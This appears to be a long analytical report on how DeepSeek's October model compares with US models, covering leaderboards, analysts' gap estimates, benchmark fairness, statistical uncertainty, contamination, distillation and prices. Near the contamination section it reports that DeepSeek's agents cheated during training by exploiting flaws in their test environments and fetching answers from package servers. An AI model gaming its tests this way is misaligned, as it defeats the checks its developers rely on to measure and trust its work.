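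On Agent Arena, which ranks models on longer jobs that involve tools, the October model came 11th overall and first among open-weight models on 20 October, based on 7,498 real sessions, according to DoNews' *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash登顶Agent Arena开源模型榜首* (2026). It led the open-weight models on four measures, including confirmed task success and how well it followed users' directions. Its "tool hallucination" rate was 0.48 percent, the seventh best overall. That rate covers only errors in using tools, so it does not contradict the poor result on factual questions. DoNews labels the brief as automatically generated, so its finer details need some caution.

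Arena's general leaderboard was less favourable to Chinese models. In the week to 22 November, the highest-ranked was Kimi K3, in 22nd place with 1488 points, so no DeepSeek model ranked above 22nd. Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1527 points. With a 39-point gap, voters would choose it over Kimi K3 only about 56 percent of the time.

### How the results compare with DeepSeek's

Where Artificial Analysis and DeepSeek ran the same benchmark on the September model, their results were close and gave no sign that DeepSeek had inflated its figures. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, DeepSeek reported 31.2 percent and Artificial Analysis found 27 percent, a difference of about three tasks. On Humanity's Last Exam, Artificial Analysis found 39 percent, slightly higher than DeepSeek's 36.8 percent.

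Both also found the September model strong at automating business software. But Artificial Analysis used its own version of AutomationBench, so its 69 percent score is not directly comparable with DeepSeek's figure.

Artificial Analysis's measurements also support two claims that DeepSeek made about the October update without giving numbers. The model produced about 230 tokens per second, roughly a fifth more than the September model's 194. It used 210 million output tokens to complete the index, about 17 percent fewer than the September model's 253 million, though small changes to the index between the two runs could explain some of that reduction. The October model still used more tokens than the median of 140 million for similar open-weight models.

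### How long the October standing lasted

The October model fell behind another open-weight model within about four weeks. Moonshot had promised to publish the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro by 4 November, and Souissi (2026), in *Google prend la tête, un seul classement ne suffit plus*, reported on 10 November that they were available to download. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46 points, 14 more than DeepSeek's model. By 15 November, it was also the highest-ranked Chinese model on Arena's web development leaderboard, in 12th place, according to IT之家.

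The US models were moving ahead at the same time. Gemini 4 Carbon took first place on the Artificial Analysis index on 28 October with 59 points, later 60. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that by 17 November, Claude Fable 5.2 led and GPT-6.2 Astra was second. Gemini 4 Neon entered in third place the next day with 61 points, according to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). The October model had been 26 points behind first place when version 5 came out, and three weeks later its score of 32 was 29 points behind third place.

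Those four new models, plus GPT-6.2 Sol and Meta's small Muse Ember, brought the number of models known to have scored higher to at least 14. The October model therefore ranked 15th at best at the start of December, compared with ninth at best in late October.

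## How large did analysts say the gap was?

In the most quoted estimate of October 2026, Robert Lea, a senior analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence, put the best Chinese models 3 percent behind the best US ones. He published it on 5 October, 12 days before DeepSeek released its October model, so it is based on the September model. Other analysts measured the gap in time, and most of their estimates fell between three and eight months.

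### The 3 percent estimate

Lea wrote that the gap had shrunk from 15 percent earlier in the year, according to *彭博：DeepSeek新模型发力，中美顶尖AI跑分差距缩至3%* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial site 金融界. Bloomberg Intelligence had also published a figure for June, which The Next Web reported in *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*.

| Period in 2026 | Gap between the best US and Chinese models |
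|---|---|
| Early in the year | 15% |
| May | about 9% |
| June | 6% |
| After the September model's release | 3% |

The newest figure matches scores from LiveBench, a public benchmark on which the September model scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best model scored 83.4. DeepSeek's model ranked sixth in the world, the highest place for a Chinese model since the company's breakthrough with R1 in 2025. Lea called it comparable to the leading systems from Anthropic and OpenAI.

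The estimate received wide coverage. 观察者网's *最新报告：美国对华AI领先优势降至3%，历史最低* (2026) presented it to Chinese readers as a record low, and 14ymedio's *China redujo "drásticamente" la ventaja de EE UU en IA* (2026) reported it in Spanish. 金融界 included two details that headlines tended to omit. Only three of LiveBench's top 15 models were Chinese, so the 3 percent figure compares the best model from each country rather than the two industries. Lea also warned that such rankings keep changing and that a high place does not guarantee profits.

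### How LiveBench works

Researchers launched LiveBench in 2024 to reduce the chance that models had seen the answers in training. They base many of its questions on recent material, such as new maths competitions, research papers and news articles, and replace questions over time.

Every question has a definite answer, and software checks each response against it, so neither people nor another model judge the responses. The original version had 18 kinds of task in six categories: mathematics, coding, reasoning, language, data analysis and following instructions. Its makers later added coding tasks for agents. A model's overall score is the average of its category scores, so each category counts equally.

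LiveBench is only loosely comparable to an intelligence test for humans, although press accounts of Lea's report likened the two. An IQ score shows where a person falls within a population, on a scale where 15 points always means the same distance from the average. LiveBench instead reports the percentage of available marks a model earned, so the meaning of one point depends on how hard the questions are.

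### What a difference of 2.3 points means

The 3 percent is the result of a simple division. The two scores differ by 2.3 points, and 2.3 is 2.8 percent of 83.4.

The percentage gap between the models is larger when measured by marks lost instead of marks earned. DeepSeek's September model lost 18.9 marks out of 100, about 14 percent more than the 16.6 lost by Anthropic's model. This comparison is arguably more useful to a customer who has to find and repair every failure.

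A percentage gap also has little room to grow when scores are high. Even a rival with a perfect score would have left the September model only 19 percent behind. Tests by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), show how much this matters. In April it ran V4-Pro, then in preview, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on the same nine benchmarks. These are five of them:

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | V4-Pro (preview) | V4-Pro's shortfall | Marks V4-Pro lost for each one GPT-5.5 lost |
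|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 99% | 96% | 3% | 4 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | 96% | 90% | 6% | 2.5 |
| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private (abstract puzzles) | 79% | 46% | 42% | 2.6 |
| PortBench (rewriting software in another language) | 78% | 44% | 44% | 2.5 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (cybersecurity) | 71% | 32% | 55% | 2.3 |

Every row of the table compares the same two models, but the shortfall ranges from 3 to 55 percent. The last column varies much less. On the mathematics test, V4-Pro scored 3 percent lower but lost roughly four times as many marks as the other model. The ratio is approximate because CAISI rounded the scores. On the four benchmarks not shown here, the shortfall was between zero and 9 percent.

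By this standard the September model still did well on LiveBench, since losing 14 percent more marks is a much smaller deficit than losing two or four times as many. But the gap on hard questions may be larger than the average suggests. Suppose that 75 of LiveBench's 100 marks are for questions that every leading model gets right. The models would then differ only on the other 25, of which Anthropic's model would have won 8.4 and DeepSeek's 6.1, a 38 percent lead for Anthropic.

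DeepSeek's own September figures show the same pattern, with its September model slightly ahead of Claude Opus 5 on Terminal-Bench 2.1 but 40 percent behind on Terminal-Bench 4.0.

### The 3 percent as a measure of trend

Lea's figure is more useful as one point in a series. An analyst who applies the same formula to the same benchmark every month can see whether the gap is growing or shrinking, even if no single value is a good measure of ability. LiveBench suits this better than most public tests because it adds new questions, which makes it harder for developers to train on the answers.

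Rising scores could still account for part of the decline. For example, if the best US model scored 70 early in the year and the best Chinese model scored 59.5, the gap would be 15 percent. If the odds of a correct answer then rose by the same factor for both, the Chinese model would score 76 when the US model reached 83.4. The gap would have fallen to 9 percent even though both models had improved equally by that measure.

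However, rising scores alone would not have narrowed the gap to 3 percent. For that to happen from those starting scores, the US model would have had to reach about 95. Anthropic's best score was 83.4, so at least some of the narrowing on LiveBench was probably real.

The month-to-month changes deserve less weight. On a test of 1,000 questions, a score near 82 percent has a standard error of about 1.2 points, so a gap of 2.3 points is not far outside what chance could produce. A single release can also move the series, as the September model did.

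Analysts measured the gap in different ways, so their percentages cannot be combined into one trend. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index put the best US model 2.7 percent ahead in March, according to China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). Two months later, Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at about 9 percent, but it used a different measure, and the gap probably had not tripled in that time.

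### Estimates in months

A more concrete measure of the gap is the time lag, or how long ago a US model first reached the best Chinese model's current level. CAISI and the research group Epoch AI have published the estimates with the clearest methods. DeepSeek estimated the lag for V4 in its technical paper, which the US think tank CFR quoted in April. Zhang Yaqin, the founding dean of an AI institute at Tsinghua University, gave another estimate in China Daily. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, assessed Moonshot's July model in *On Kimi K3*.

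| Source | What it compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang, in China Daily | Chinese and US models in general | 2 to 3 months |
| DeepSeek, quoted by CFR | V4 Preview and the leading models | 3 to 6 months |
| Epoch AI | The best open-weight and closed models, January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| thezvi | Kimi K3 and the best closed models | At least 4 months, probably 6 |
| Epoch AI | Chinese and US models since 2023 | 7 months on average |
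| CAISI | V4-Pro (preview) and the leading US models | About 8 months |

The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, gave a wider range of 3 to 12 months in a 2026 report, according to a Chinese translation on the site Huxiu. The report's examples include Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.2, so the range describes models from around the start of the year.

#### CAISI's eight months

CAISI used item response theory, a statistical method from school testing. The method treats each model as a student and each benchmark task as an exam question. It estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty by finding the values that best fit the full record of successes and failures.

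If a model has ability θ and a task has difficulty δ, the chance of success is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

When a model's ability equals a task's difficulty, the model succeeds half the time. CAISI converts abilities to a points scale on which every 200 points triples the odds of success. GPT-5.5 scored 1260 points, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999 and V4-Pro scored 800, each with a margin of error of just under 30.

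The 460-point gap between GPT-5.5 and V4-Pro means that GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were about 12.5 times V4-Pro's. If GPT-5.5 solves a task half the time, the formula gives V4-Pro a 7 percent chance. If GPT-5.5 solves an easier task 99 percent of the time, V4-Pro's chance is 89 percent. Because of this ceiling effect, the same difference in ability produces a gap of 43 percentage points on the harder task and 10 on the easier one.

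To estimate the gap in months, CAISI plotted the ability of 35 models against their release dates, using results from 16 benchmarks. V4-Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released roughly eight months earlier. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, V4-Pro was about level with US models that were two months old.

CAISI chose its benchmarks before seeing the results, so it did not cherry-pick tests on which DeepSeek did badly. Two of the benchmarks were not public. CAISI also reproduced DeepSeek's own score on GPQA-Diamond to check that it was running the model properly.

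The weighting counted against DeepSeek. Five subject areas had equal weight, so the single cybersecurity benchmark counted as much as three mathematics competitions combined. V4-Pro nearly matched GPT-5.5 in mathematics and was weakest in cybersecurity, where CAISI had estimated the model's score from only some of the tasks. Giving mathematics most of the weight would shorten the estimated lag.

The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* objected that CAISI probably has its own political agenda, and that an independent index showed a roughly constant gap where CAISI's chart showed a widening one. The index bears more on whether the gap is growing than on the eight-month estimate, because a constant gap can also be eight months long.

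CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute later again found a wide gap in cybersecurity. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) placed Kimi K3 "significantly below" the newest frontier models. Kimi K3 scored 32.2 percent overall, compared with an average of 76.2 percent for leading US models, according to Shen's *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026). But on general tests that month, Kimi K3 ranked close behind the US leaders.

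#### Epoch AI's four and seven months

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. By this measure, every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States. Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14 months.

DeepSeek-V3.2 is a typical case. It came out in December 2025 with a score of 146.5, seven and a half months after OpenAI's o3 passed that level in April.

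Epoch AI's shorter figure compares open-weight models with closed ones, regardless of country. From January to May 2026, the best open-weight models were four months and eight index points behind. The figure is relevant to DeepSeek, which publishes its weights, but it does not measure the gap between Chinese and US models.

The gap in months is shorter than the gap in points suggests because progress comes in jumps. The frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024, and at that rate eight points would take seven months. Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026, almost eight points below GPT-5.5 Pro, which appeared three days later. But Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed 151.6 only five months earlier, in November 2025.

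These lags are imprecise. Epoch AI's uncertainty range for Kimi K2.6's score runs from 148 to 159, a spread equal to about nine months of progress at the frontier's usual pace.

### Why 3 percent and eight months can both be right

The two estimates are for different DeepSeek models. CAISI tested the V4-Pro preview in April, while Lea's figure depends on the September model, which outside testers found better than even the August version of V4-Pro. Epoch AI's averages also end before September. None of these lags can be applied directly to the September model, let alone the October one.

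The choice of tests probably matters as much. If all of LiveBench's questions were equally hard, the September model's deficit there would equal only about 29 points on CAISI's scale, compared with V4-Pro's deficit of 460 in the spring. A mix of easy and hard questions would make the September deficit larger, but is unlikely to explain the whole difference between the two figures. CAISI gave a fifth of the weight in its tests to cybersecurity and another fifth to abstract puzzles. V4-Pro was weak in both areas, and LiveBench has no cybersecurity category.

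The measured gap can depend on how hard the tests are. Kimi K3.1 Pro's gap grew from three points to 12 when Artificial Analysis adopted harder tests in the October revision of its index.

Time lags can also mislead, because they depend on how fast the leaders are improving. When progress speeds up, a follower can be fewer months behind but further behind in ability. Mowshowitz made this point about Kimi K3, writing that the lag was shorter than before "but the months are denser now".

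Some forecasts were unfavourable to China by the end of November. In *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Ahmed (2026) warned of a lag of up to nine months, citing export controls and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs).

### Models that the public cannot use

All these comparisons leave out unreleased models, which outside testers cannot put on a public leaderboard. The leading US laboratories have stronger models than the ones they sell. In July, RANE's *Moonshot's K3 Matches Capabilities of Advanced U.S. AI Models* (2026) noted that the rankings in which Kimi K3 did well excluded Anthropic's Mythos, which was not publicly available.

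The gap between release dates can differ from the real lag, depending on how long each side holds a finished model. For example, a US laboratory might hold a model for three months, while a Chinese laboratory releases an equally good one a month after finishing it. If the releases are four months apart, the Chinese laboratory was six months behind. Chinese companies have unreleased models too, and DeepSeek was reportedly testing V4.1-Pro in November, so the real lag could also be shorter than the release dates suggest.

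## Were the comparisons fair?

DeepSeek's set-up for the DeepSWE comparison was mostly fair. The company used the benchmark's official harness and reported a higher score for Claude Opus 5 than Anthropic had. The choice of rivals was weaker, because the main table left out newer US models. The three-point lead on 113 tasks is also too small to show which model is better.

### The choice of rivals

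A model looks stronger when compared with older competitors. According to dates in LLM Reference, GPT-5.6 had been generally available for 14 weeks by 17 October, and Anthropic had reported Claude Opus 5's DeepSWE score 12 weeks earlier. Kimi K3 also dated from July. DeepSeek's table included no models from Google or Meta and none from OpenAI's GPT-6 generation. Anthropic also had a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, whose system card dates from September.

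Two of the missing models, Meta's Muse Wonder and Google's Gemini 4 Argon, had higher DeepSWE scores than the October model. Google reported 77.9 percent for Gemini 4 Argon in mini-SWE-agent. LLM Reference recorded that figure on 17 October, so DeepSeek may have had little time to add it.

A less obvious omission is Gemini 3.8 Flash, which appears in neither DeepSeek's table nor its chart. It scored 73.8 percent on Datacurve's own leaderboard in September, almost level with GPT-6 Astra's 74.1. Google sells it under the same "Flash" label that DeepSeek uses for its small, cheap models. Someone choosing an inexpensive coding model would probably learn more from a comparison with Gemini 3.8 Flash than from one with Claude Opus 5.

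In DeepSeek's defence, the chart does include GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Fable 5. Replacing GPT-5.6 Sol with Astra in the table would have changed little on DeepSWE, where about one point separates them. It could have mattered more on tests such as ExploitGym, a cybersecurity benchmark in DeepSeek's September table. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports ExploitGym scores of 42.4 percent for Astra and 30.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

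### The harness

DeepSeek's technical report on the September model shows how much the harness can change a score. DeepSeek kept the model, its settings and the tasks the same and changed only the harness.

| Harness | DeepSWE v1.1 | Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE-agent | 74.2% | 90.3% |
| DeepSeek Harness, Minimal mode | 72.6% | 90.6% |
| DeepSeek Harness, Standard mode | 70.5% | 85.8% |
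| Claude Code (Anthropic) | 69.8% | 88.0% |
| DeepSeek Harness, PTC mode | 67.6% | 85.8% |
| Pi | 66.2% | 86.1% |
| Codex (OpenAI) | 65.6% | 84.1% |
| OpenCode | 65.5% | 85.0% |

The DeepSWE scores span 8.7 points, almost three times the October model's lead over Claude Opus 5. Even the harness version makes a small difference. DeepSeek's scores ranged from 68.4 to 69.8 percent across four versions of Claude Code.

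DeepSWE's official harness, mini-SWE-agent, happened to suit DeepSeek's model. The September model did best in mini-SWE-agent and the Minimal mode of DeepSeek's own harness, the two harnesses whose only tool is a command line. DeepSeek had done some of the model's reinforcement learning in Minimal mode, but training in a harness cannot fully explain the results, because DeepSeek also trained the model in Claude Code, OpenCode and Pi, where it scored lower.

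DeepSeek's ranking on Terminal-Bench 2.1 depended on the harness. DeepSeek reported a score of 90.6 percent using its own harness, Minimal mode, compared with 89.1 percent for Claude Opus 5. The September model scored 88.0 percent in Claude Code, which would have placed it fifth, behind Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3.

DeepSeek said it had optimised the October model for DeepSeek Harness, Tencent's CodeBuddy and WorkBuddy, "and more". It did not name mini-SWE-agent, the harness behind its headline score, so there is no sign that it tuned the model specially for that harness. A customer with a different harness should still expect a different result. Anthropic and OpenAI also make harnesses for their own models, so those models may not perform at their best with only a command line.

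### Reasoning effort

These DeepSWE v1.1 results show how much reasoning effort can change a score. The figures for the older US models come from Datacurve's *DeepSWE v1.1* (2026).

| Model | Tester | Lower setting | Top setting | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September model | DeepSeek | 66.0% (25 out of 100) | 74.2% (100) | 8.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 57.7% (low) | 68.8% (max) | 11.1 |
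| GPT-5.5 | Datacurve | 54% (medium) | 67% (extra high) | 13 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Datacurve | 49% (medium) | 59% (max) | 10 |

A tester could create a large lead by giving one model more effort than another. For example, the September model at full effort beats Claude Opus 5 at low effort by more than 16 points. DeepSeek avoided this in its September table, which labels every model's score, including those of rivals, as a "Max" result.

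Models run at the same labeled setting can do different amounts of work, because each developer decides what its top setting does. In Datacurve's June tests, Claude Opus 4.8 wrote an average of 135,000 tokens per task at its top setting, while GPT-5.5 wrote 46,000. When Artificial Analysis ran its index, it found DeepSeek's October model somewhat wordy at full effort.

Comparing every model at its best is still a reasonable convention, and the alternatives have their own problems. A fixed token limit, for example, would penalise models that write a lot of cheap text. DeepSeek's chart addresses the issue by showing what each result cost, but the table does not include costs.

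### Did DeepSeek run its rivals' tests itself?

DeepSeek did not say where its rivals' scores came from. A company that reruns a rival's model can test both models under identical conditions, but it has little reason to look for the settings that suit the rival. Copying a published score avoids that conflict of interest, but the score may come from a different number of attempts, a different test harness or an earlier version of the model.

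DeepSeek appears to have copied at least some of its competitors' scores. It listed DeepSWE scores of 74.0 percent for Claude Opus 5 and 73.0 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Datacurve's leaderboard shows whole percentages, so the zeros after the decimal point could be padding. OpenAI's launch table for GPT-5.6 had 72.7, which also rounds to 73. For Kimi K3, DeepSeek listed 67.5 percent, one point below the 68.5 that Datacurve measured, so that figure probably came from somewhere else.

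Whatever their origin, DeepSeek's figures did not systematically understate US models' scores. Anthropic reported 68.8 percent for Claude Opus 5 at maximum effort, averaged over five trials. DeepSeek used 74.0 percent, so the lead it claimed in October was three points rather than eight. On ExploitGym, it listed GPT-5.6 Sol at 33.7 percent, also higher than the 30.3 percent that OpenAI gives.

Results can also vary between testers. The two scores for Claude Opus 5 on the same benchmark differ by 5.2 points, more than the lead DeepSeek claimed. DeepSeek's own documents differ slightly too. The September model's score on NL2Repo-Bench is 65.4 percent in the technical report and 64.0 percent in AMAImedia's copy of the model card.

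Most of these doubts would go away if a neutral organisation ran every model in the same way. Datacurve does this for its leaderboard, but DeepSeek itself reported the October model's 77 percent.

### How much of the lead could be chance?

The standard error estimates how much a score would change with another sample of equally hard tasks. If a model solves a share p of n tasks, with one attempt at each, the standard error is

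√(p(1 − p) / n)

A score of 77 percent on 100 tasks has a standard error of √(0.77 × 0.23 / 100), or about 4.2 points. DeepSWE v1.1 has 113 tasks, which lowers the standard error only to 4.0 points. The 95 percent confidence interval is about two standard errors each way, or roughly 69 to 85 percent.

The lead is more uncertain than either score alone, because both scores are uncertain. Claude Opus 5's score of 74 percent has a standard error of 4.1 points. If the two models had faced separate sets of tasks, the standard error of the difference would be √(4.0² + 4.1²), or 5.7 points. The October model's three-point lead would then fall short of the roughly 11 points needed to rule out chance at the usual 95 percent level.

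This calculation overstates the uncertainty for two reasons. The first is that testers make several attempts at each task, which averages out some of the luck. DeepSeek made eight attempts per task in September. If half the variance came from luck on individual attempts, that would reduce the standard error of a single score from 4.0 points to about 3.0.

Both models faced the same tasks, so only the tasks on which they differ affect the lead. Suppose, for simplicity, that each model either always or never solves a given task. The October model solves 87 and Claude Opus 5 solves 84. If 75 of those are the same tasks, the October model alone solves 12 and Opus 5 alone solves nine. Twelve wins out of 21 is weak evidence that the October model is better, because a fair coin tossed 21 times comes up heads at least 12 times in about one case in three. Even if the October model solved everything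 that Opus 5 did and three tasks more, that would be like tossing three heads in a row, which happens one time in eight.

Published margins of error can understate the uncertainty in these scores. In Datacurve's June results, GPT-5.5 scored 67 percent, plus or minus 6, and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 59 percent, plus or minus 2. Epoch AI describes the leaderboard's intervals as run-to-run, so they cover only how much a model's score changes when it repeats the same 113 tasks, not the uncertainty from the choice of tasks.

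The same arithmetic makes some of Claude Opus 5's wins less certain. Its 9.5-point lead on Terminal-Bench 4.0 comes from 66 tasks, and the standard error of that difference is 8.6 points if the tasks are treated as separate.

### Contamination

Contamination means a benchmark's problems, or close copies, were in a model's training data. The model may then recall an answer instead of working it out, in which case its score will overstate how well it does on new problems.

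Datacurve designed DeepSWE to prevent this by writing new tasks. An agent might still find the answer in a project's history if the project's developers had independently added the feature that a task asks for. Datacurve searched the original projects for such features as of 5 June 2026 and found none. Version 1.1 also deletes later history from the agent's copy of the project.

That search does not cover what models learned in training after June. A developer that collects code from the web could accidentally include Datacurve's published task files in its training data. This is slightly more likely for DeepSeek's October model than for GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Opus 5, because DeepSeek had more time to pick up the files. There is no direct evidence that this happened.

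#### Training on similar tasks

DeepSeek's technical report describes a training practice that is milder than contamination but could also raise the score. To train the September model as a coding agent, DeepSeek automatically built tasks from its employees' and partners' work sessions and from popular public projects on GitHub. For each task, an AI agent chose a starting point in a project's history, invented a substantial change and specified how to check it. Other agents built the tests, attempted the task and looked for faults.

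This is close to how Datacurve's writers made DeepSWE. Some projects may well appear in both sets of tasks, because DeepSWE also uses active open-source projects and DeepSeek, in describing how it built its tasks, mentions no step to exclude them. Training on such tasks is legitimate and should also make a model better at real programming, but it may help more on DeepSWE than on work that looks different.

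DeepSeek also measured its model's DeepSWE score repeatedly during training. A developer that does this can end up choosing a version that scored well by chance. If five equally good versions have scores that vary randomly with a standard deviation of two points, the highest of the five scores will be about 2.3 points too high on average. DeepSeek did not say that it chose a version this way, and other developers can do the same with any public benchmark.

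Datacurve scored V4-Pro, then in preview, at 8 percent on the original version of DeepSWE. By September, DeepSeek was reporting 62.7 percent for V4-Pro on v1.1. The revised grading cannot explain much of the rise, since no configuration that Datacurve ran on both versions had its score change by more than 9.1 points. In between, DeepSeek had released an official V4-Pro with better agent skills, so most of the gain could be real. It could also partly reflect training aimed at this kind of test, or differences in how the two companies ran the model.

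#### Checks on DeepSeek's models

The best check for contamination is to test a model on problems that did not exist or were not public when the developer trained it. For example, OpenAI was concerned that GPT-6 Astra might have seen old software vulnerabilities, so it built a new cybersecurity test from vulnerabilities dating from June to August 2026.

DeepSeek ran a related check on the September model before its final training, measuring how well it predicted text from internal documents, private code and academic material held out for testing. The September model did better than both V4 models on every set. This suggests that its improvement was not confined to public benchmarks, but it is not specific evidence about DeepSWE. The October model's score on the private tasks of FrontierCode 2.0, the highest of any open-weight model, is more informative, because such a score would be surprising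 if the model's coding ability came mainly from memorised answers.

DeepSeek also disclosed that its own models cheated during training, when agents exploited security flaws in their test environments and got answers from servers that supply software packages. For its coding tests, DeepSeek restricted internet access, removed project histories and cleared stored files that might contain solutions, but it still saw some attempts to find shortcuts. Grading in a separate container, as DeepSWE v1.1 does, blocks several of these shortcuts.

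### Distillation

In the simplest form of distillation, a developer sends many questions to a stronger model and trains its own model to produce similar answers. The developer's model can gain abilities that would have cost much more to develop from scratch.

On 8 September 2026, two days before DeepSeek released its September model, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models. The six included DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Distillation is common and not illegal in itself, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict customers' use of it to build competing models.

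Chinese officials had already answered the charge in July talks with the United States, where they defended distillation as a standard technique, according to *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (Reuters, 2026). In the same article, an unnamed US official said Washington considered distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

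DeepSeek openly uses one kind of distillation. In the last stage of training the September model, it used more than 40 teacher models to assess the model's answers. The teachers were probably models that DeepSeek could run itself, rather than Claude or ChatGPT. The method compares the student's probabilities for every possible next token with the teacher's, and companies that sell access to closed models do not provide that much detail. DeepSeek says in its report that some teachers may have come from different stages of its own development. This does not settle the US accusation, because a developer could use a rival's written answers at an earlier stage.

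Distillation does not by itself make a benchmark comparison unfair. If a model can solve new tasks, its score is accurate however it learned to solve them. The accusation of distillation matters more for claims about how cheaply DeepSeek can develop models, because a company that learns from a rival's model benefits from the rival's spending.

Many people suspect that distilled models do better on benchmarks than in real use. This is plausible, because a model trained on another model's answers may copy them for familiar kinds of questions without learning to handle unfamiliar ones. To test this, researchers would have to compare two versions of the same model, one trained with distillation and one without, on both benchmarks and everyday work. DeepSeek has not published such a comparison for its September or October model. It claimed that the September model could complete "over 95% of real-world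 tasks", but did not say which tasks it had counted.

The outside results also do not settle whether the October model was distilled from US models. It did well in Arena's votes on web development and badly on Terminal-Bench-Science, but a small model with gaps in its knowledge could show the same pattern without distillation.

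## What does the model cost per token and per task?

DeepSeek's lowest prices for the October model are $0.003 per million tokens of cached input, $0.15 for new input and $0.60 for output. In tests by Artificial Analysis, the model cost an average of $0.26 per task, compared with $0.72 for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and $5.98 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. The often repeated claim that DeepSeek is "more than 100 times cheaper" than a leading US model is about an older DeepSeek model.

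### Prices per million tokens

DeepSeek charges twice its off-peak prices during peak hours, which are 01:00 to 04:00 and 06:00 to 10:00 UTC, Monday to Friday. In Beijing, that is 9 am to noon and 2 pm to 6 pm, most of the working day. Office hours in New York are entirely off-peak.

DeepSeek set these prices for the September model. The October update seems to have left them alone, since Artificial Analysis lists the same peak rates for both versions. These were the list prices in October, in dollars per million tokens:

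| Model | Cached input | New input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| October model, off-peak | $0.003 | $0.15 | $0.60 |
| October model, peak | $0.006 | $0.30 | $1.20 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, up to 100,000 tokens | – | $0.10 | $0.50 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | – | $0.75 | $3.75 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | $0.10 | $2 | $10 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | – | $2 | $10 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $0.20 | $4 | $20 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $0.40 | $4 | $20 |
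| Claude Opus 5 | $0.50 | $5 | $25 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $1.00 | $10 | $50 |

The two US models in DeepSeek's results table, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, already had cheaper successors. GPT-6.1 Sol costs half as much per token as GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol after just 7 days* (2026). Anthropic launched Opus 5.5 at 20 percent less than Opus 5 and cut the cached rate by 60 percent, according to Franzen's *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks* (2026).

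Some of these prices are temporary. Google will double the price of Gemini 3.8 Flash on 1 January 2027, and OpenAI promised the current GPT-5.6 Sol rates only until 21 November, according to the article *硅谷AI杀疯了，DeepSeek们的性价比还剩多少？* on the Chinese business site TMTPost.

The price gap between DeepSeek and the US companies is widest on cached input. Compared with the October model off-peak, Claude Opus 5.5 costs 27 times as much for new input, 33 times as much for output and 67 times as much for cached input.

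DeepSeek does not always have the lowest price, though. Claude Haiku 5.5 costs less than even DeepSeek's off-peak rates for new input and output, and it scored 36 on the October version of the Artificial Analysis index, four points more than DeepSeek's model. Its low price covers only requests of up to 100,000 tokens, a limit that an agent working on a large software project can easily exceed. TMTPost reports that larger requests cost half as much as they did with the previous version of Haiku, which works out to about $0.50 for new input and $2.50 for output. Franzen's September price table also listed a "Contributor" rate for Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 of $0.10 for input and $0.20 for output.

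### A worked example

Suppose an agent reads 2 million tokens while making a change to a program, 95 percent of them from the cache, and writes 30,000.

| | Tokens | October model, off-peak | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cached input | 1,900,000 | $0.006 | $0.38 |
| New input | 100,000 | $0.015 | $0.50 |
| Output | 30,000 | $0.018 | $0.60 |
| Total | | $0.039 | $1.48 |

The Opus column uses $5 per million for new input instead of $4, because Anthropic charges extra for text it stores for later steps. DeepSeek has no separate charge for this. For the same tokens, Opus 5.5 costs 38 times as much as the October model off-peak and 19 times as much at peak hours.

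Cost depends heavily on the share of input that is cached. If only half of the 2 million tokens came from the cache, the October model would cost $0.171, more than four times as much, and Opus 5.5 would cost $5.80. Agents can lose the discount through small design mistakes. A cache usually works only when a request begins with exactly the same text as an earlier one, so putting the current time at the top of every request may mean paying the full rate for everything below it.

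Comparisons that count only cached input exaggerate the difference in total cost. Franzen calculated that rereading 500,000 cached tokens 100 times would cost $0.15 with DeepSeek off-peak and $25 with Claude Opus 5, about 167 times as much. But cached input accounts for only 15 percent of DeepSeek's bill in the worked example.

### Why price per token can mislead

The worked example assumes that both models use the same number of tokens, but in practice they don't. Artificial Analysis found a large difference between the September model and Grok 4.5, whose overall scores were almost equal:

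| | September model | Grok 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Average price per million tokens | $0.18 | $1.21 |
| Output tokens per task | 89,000 | 27,000 |
| Reasoning tokens included in that output | 63,000 | 10,000 |
| Cost per task | $0.27 | $1.04 |

Grok 4.5 cost 6.6 times as much per token as the September model but only 3.9 times as much per task, because the September model generated more than three times as much text. Most of the extra text was reasoning.

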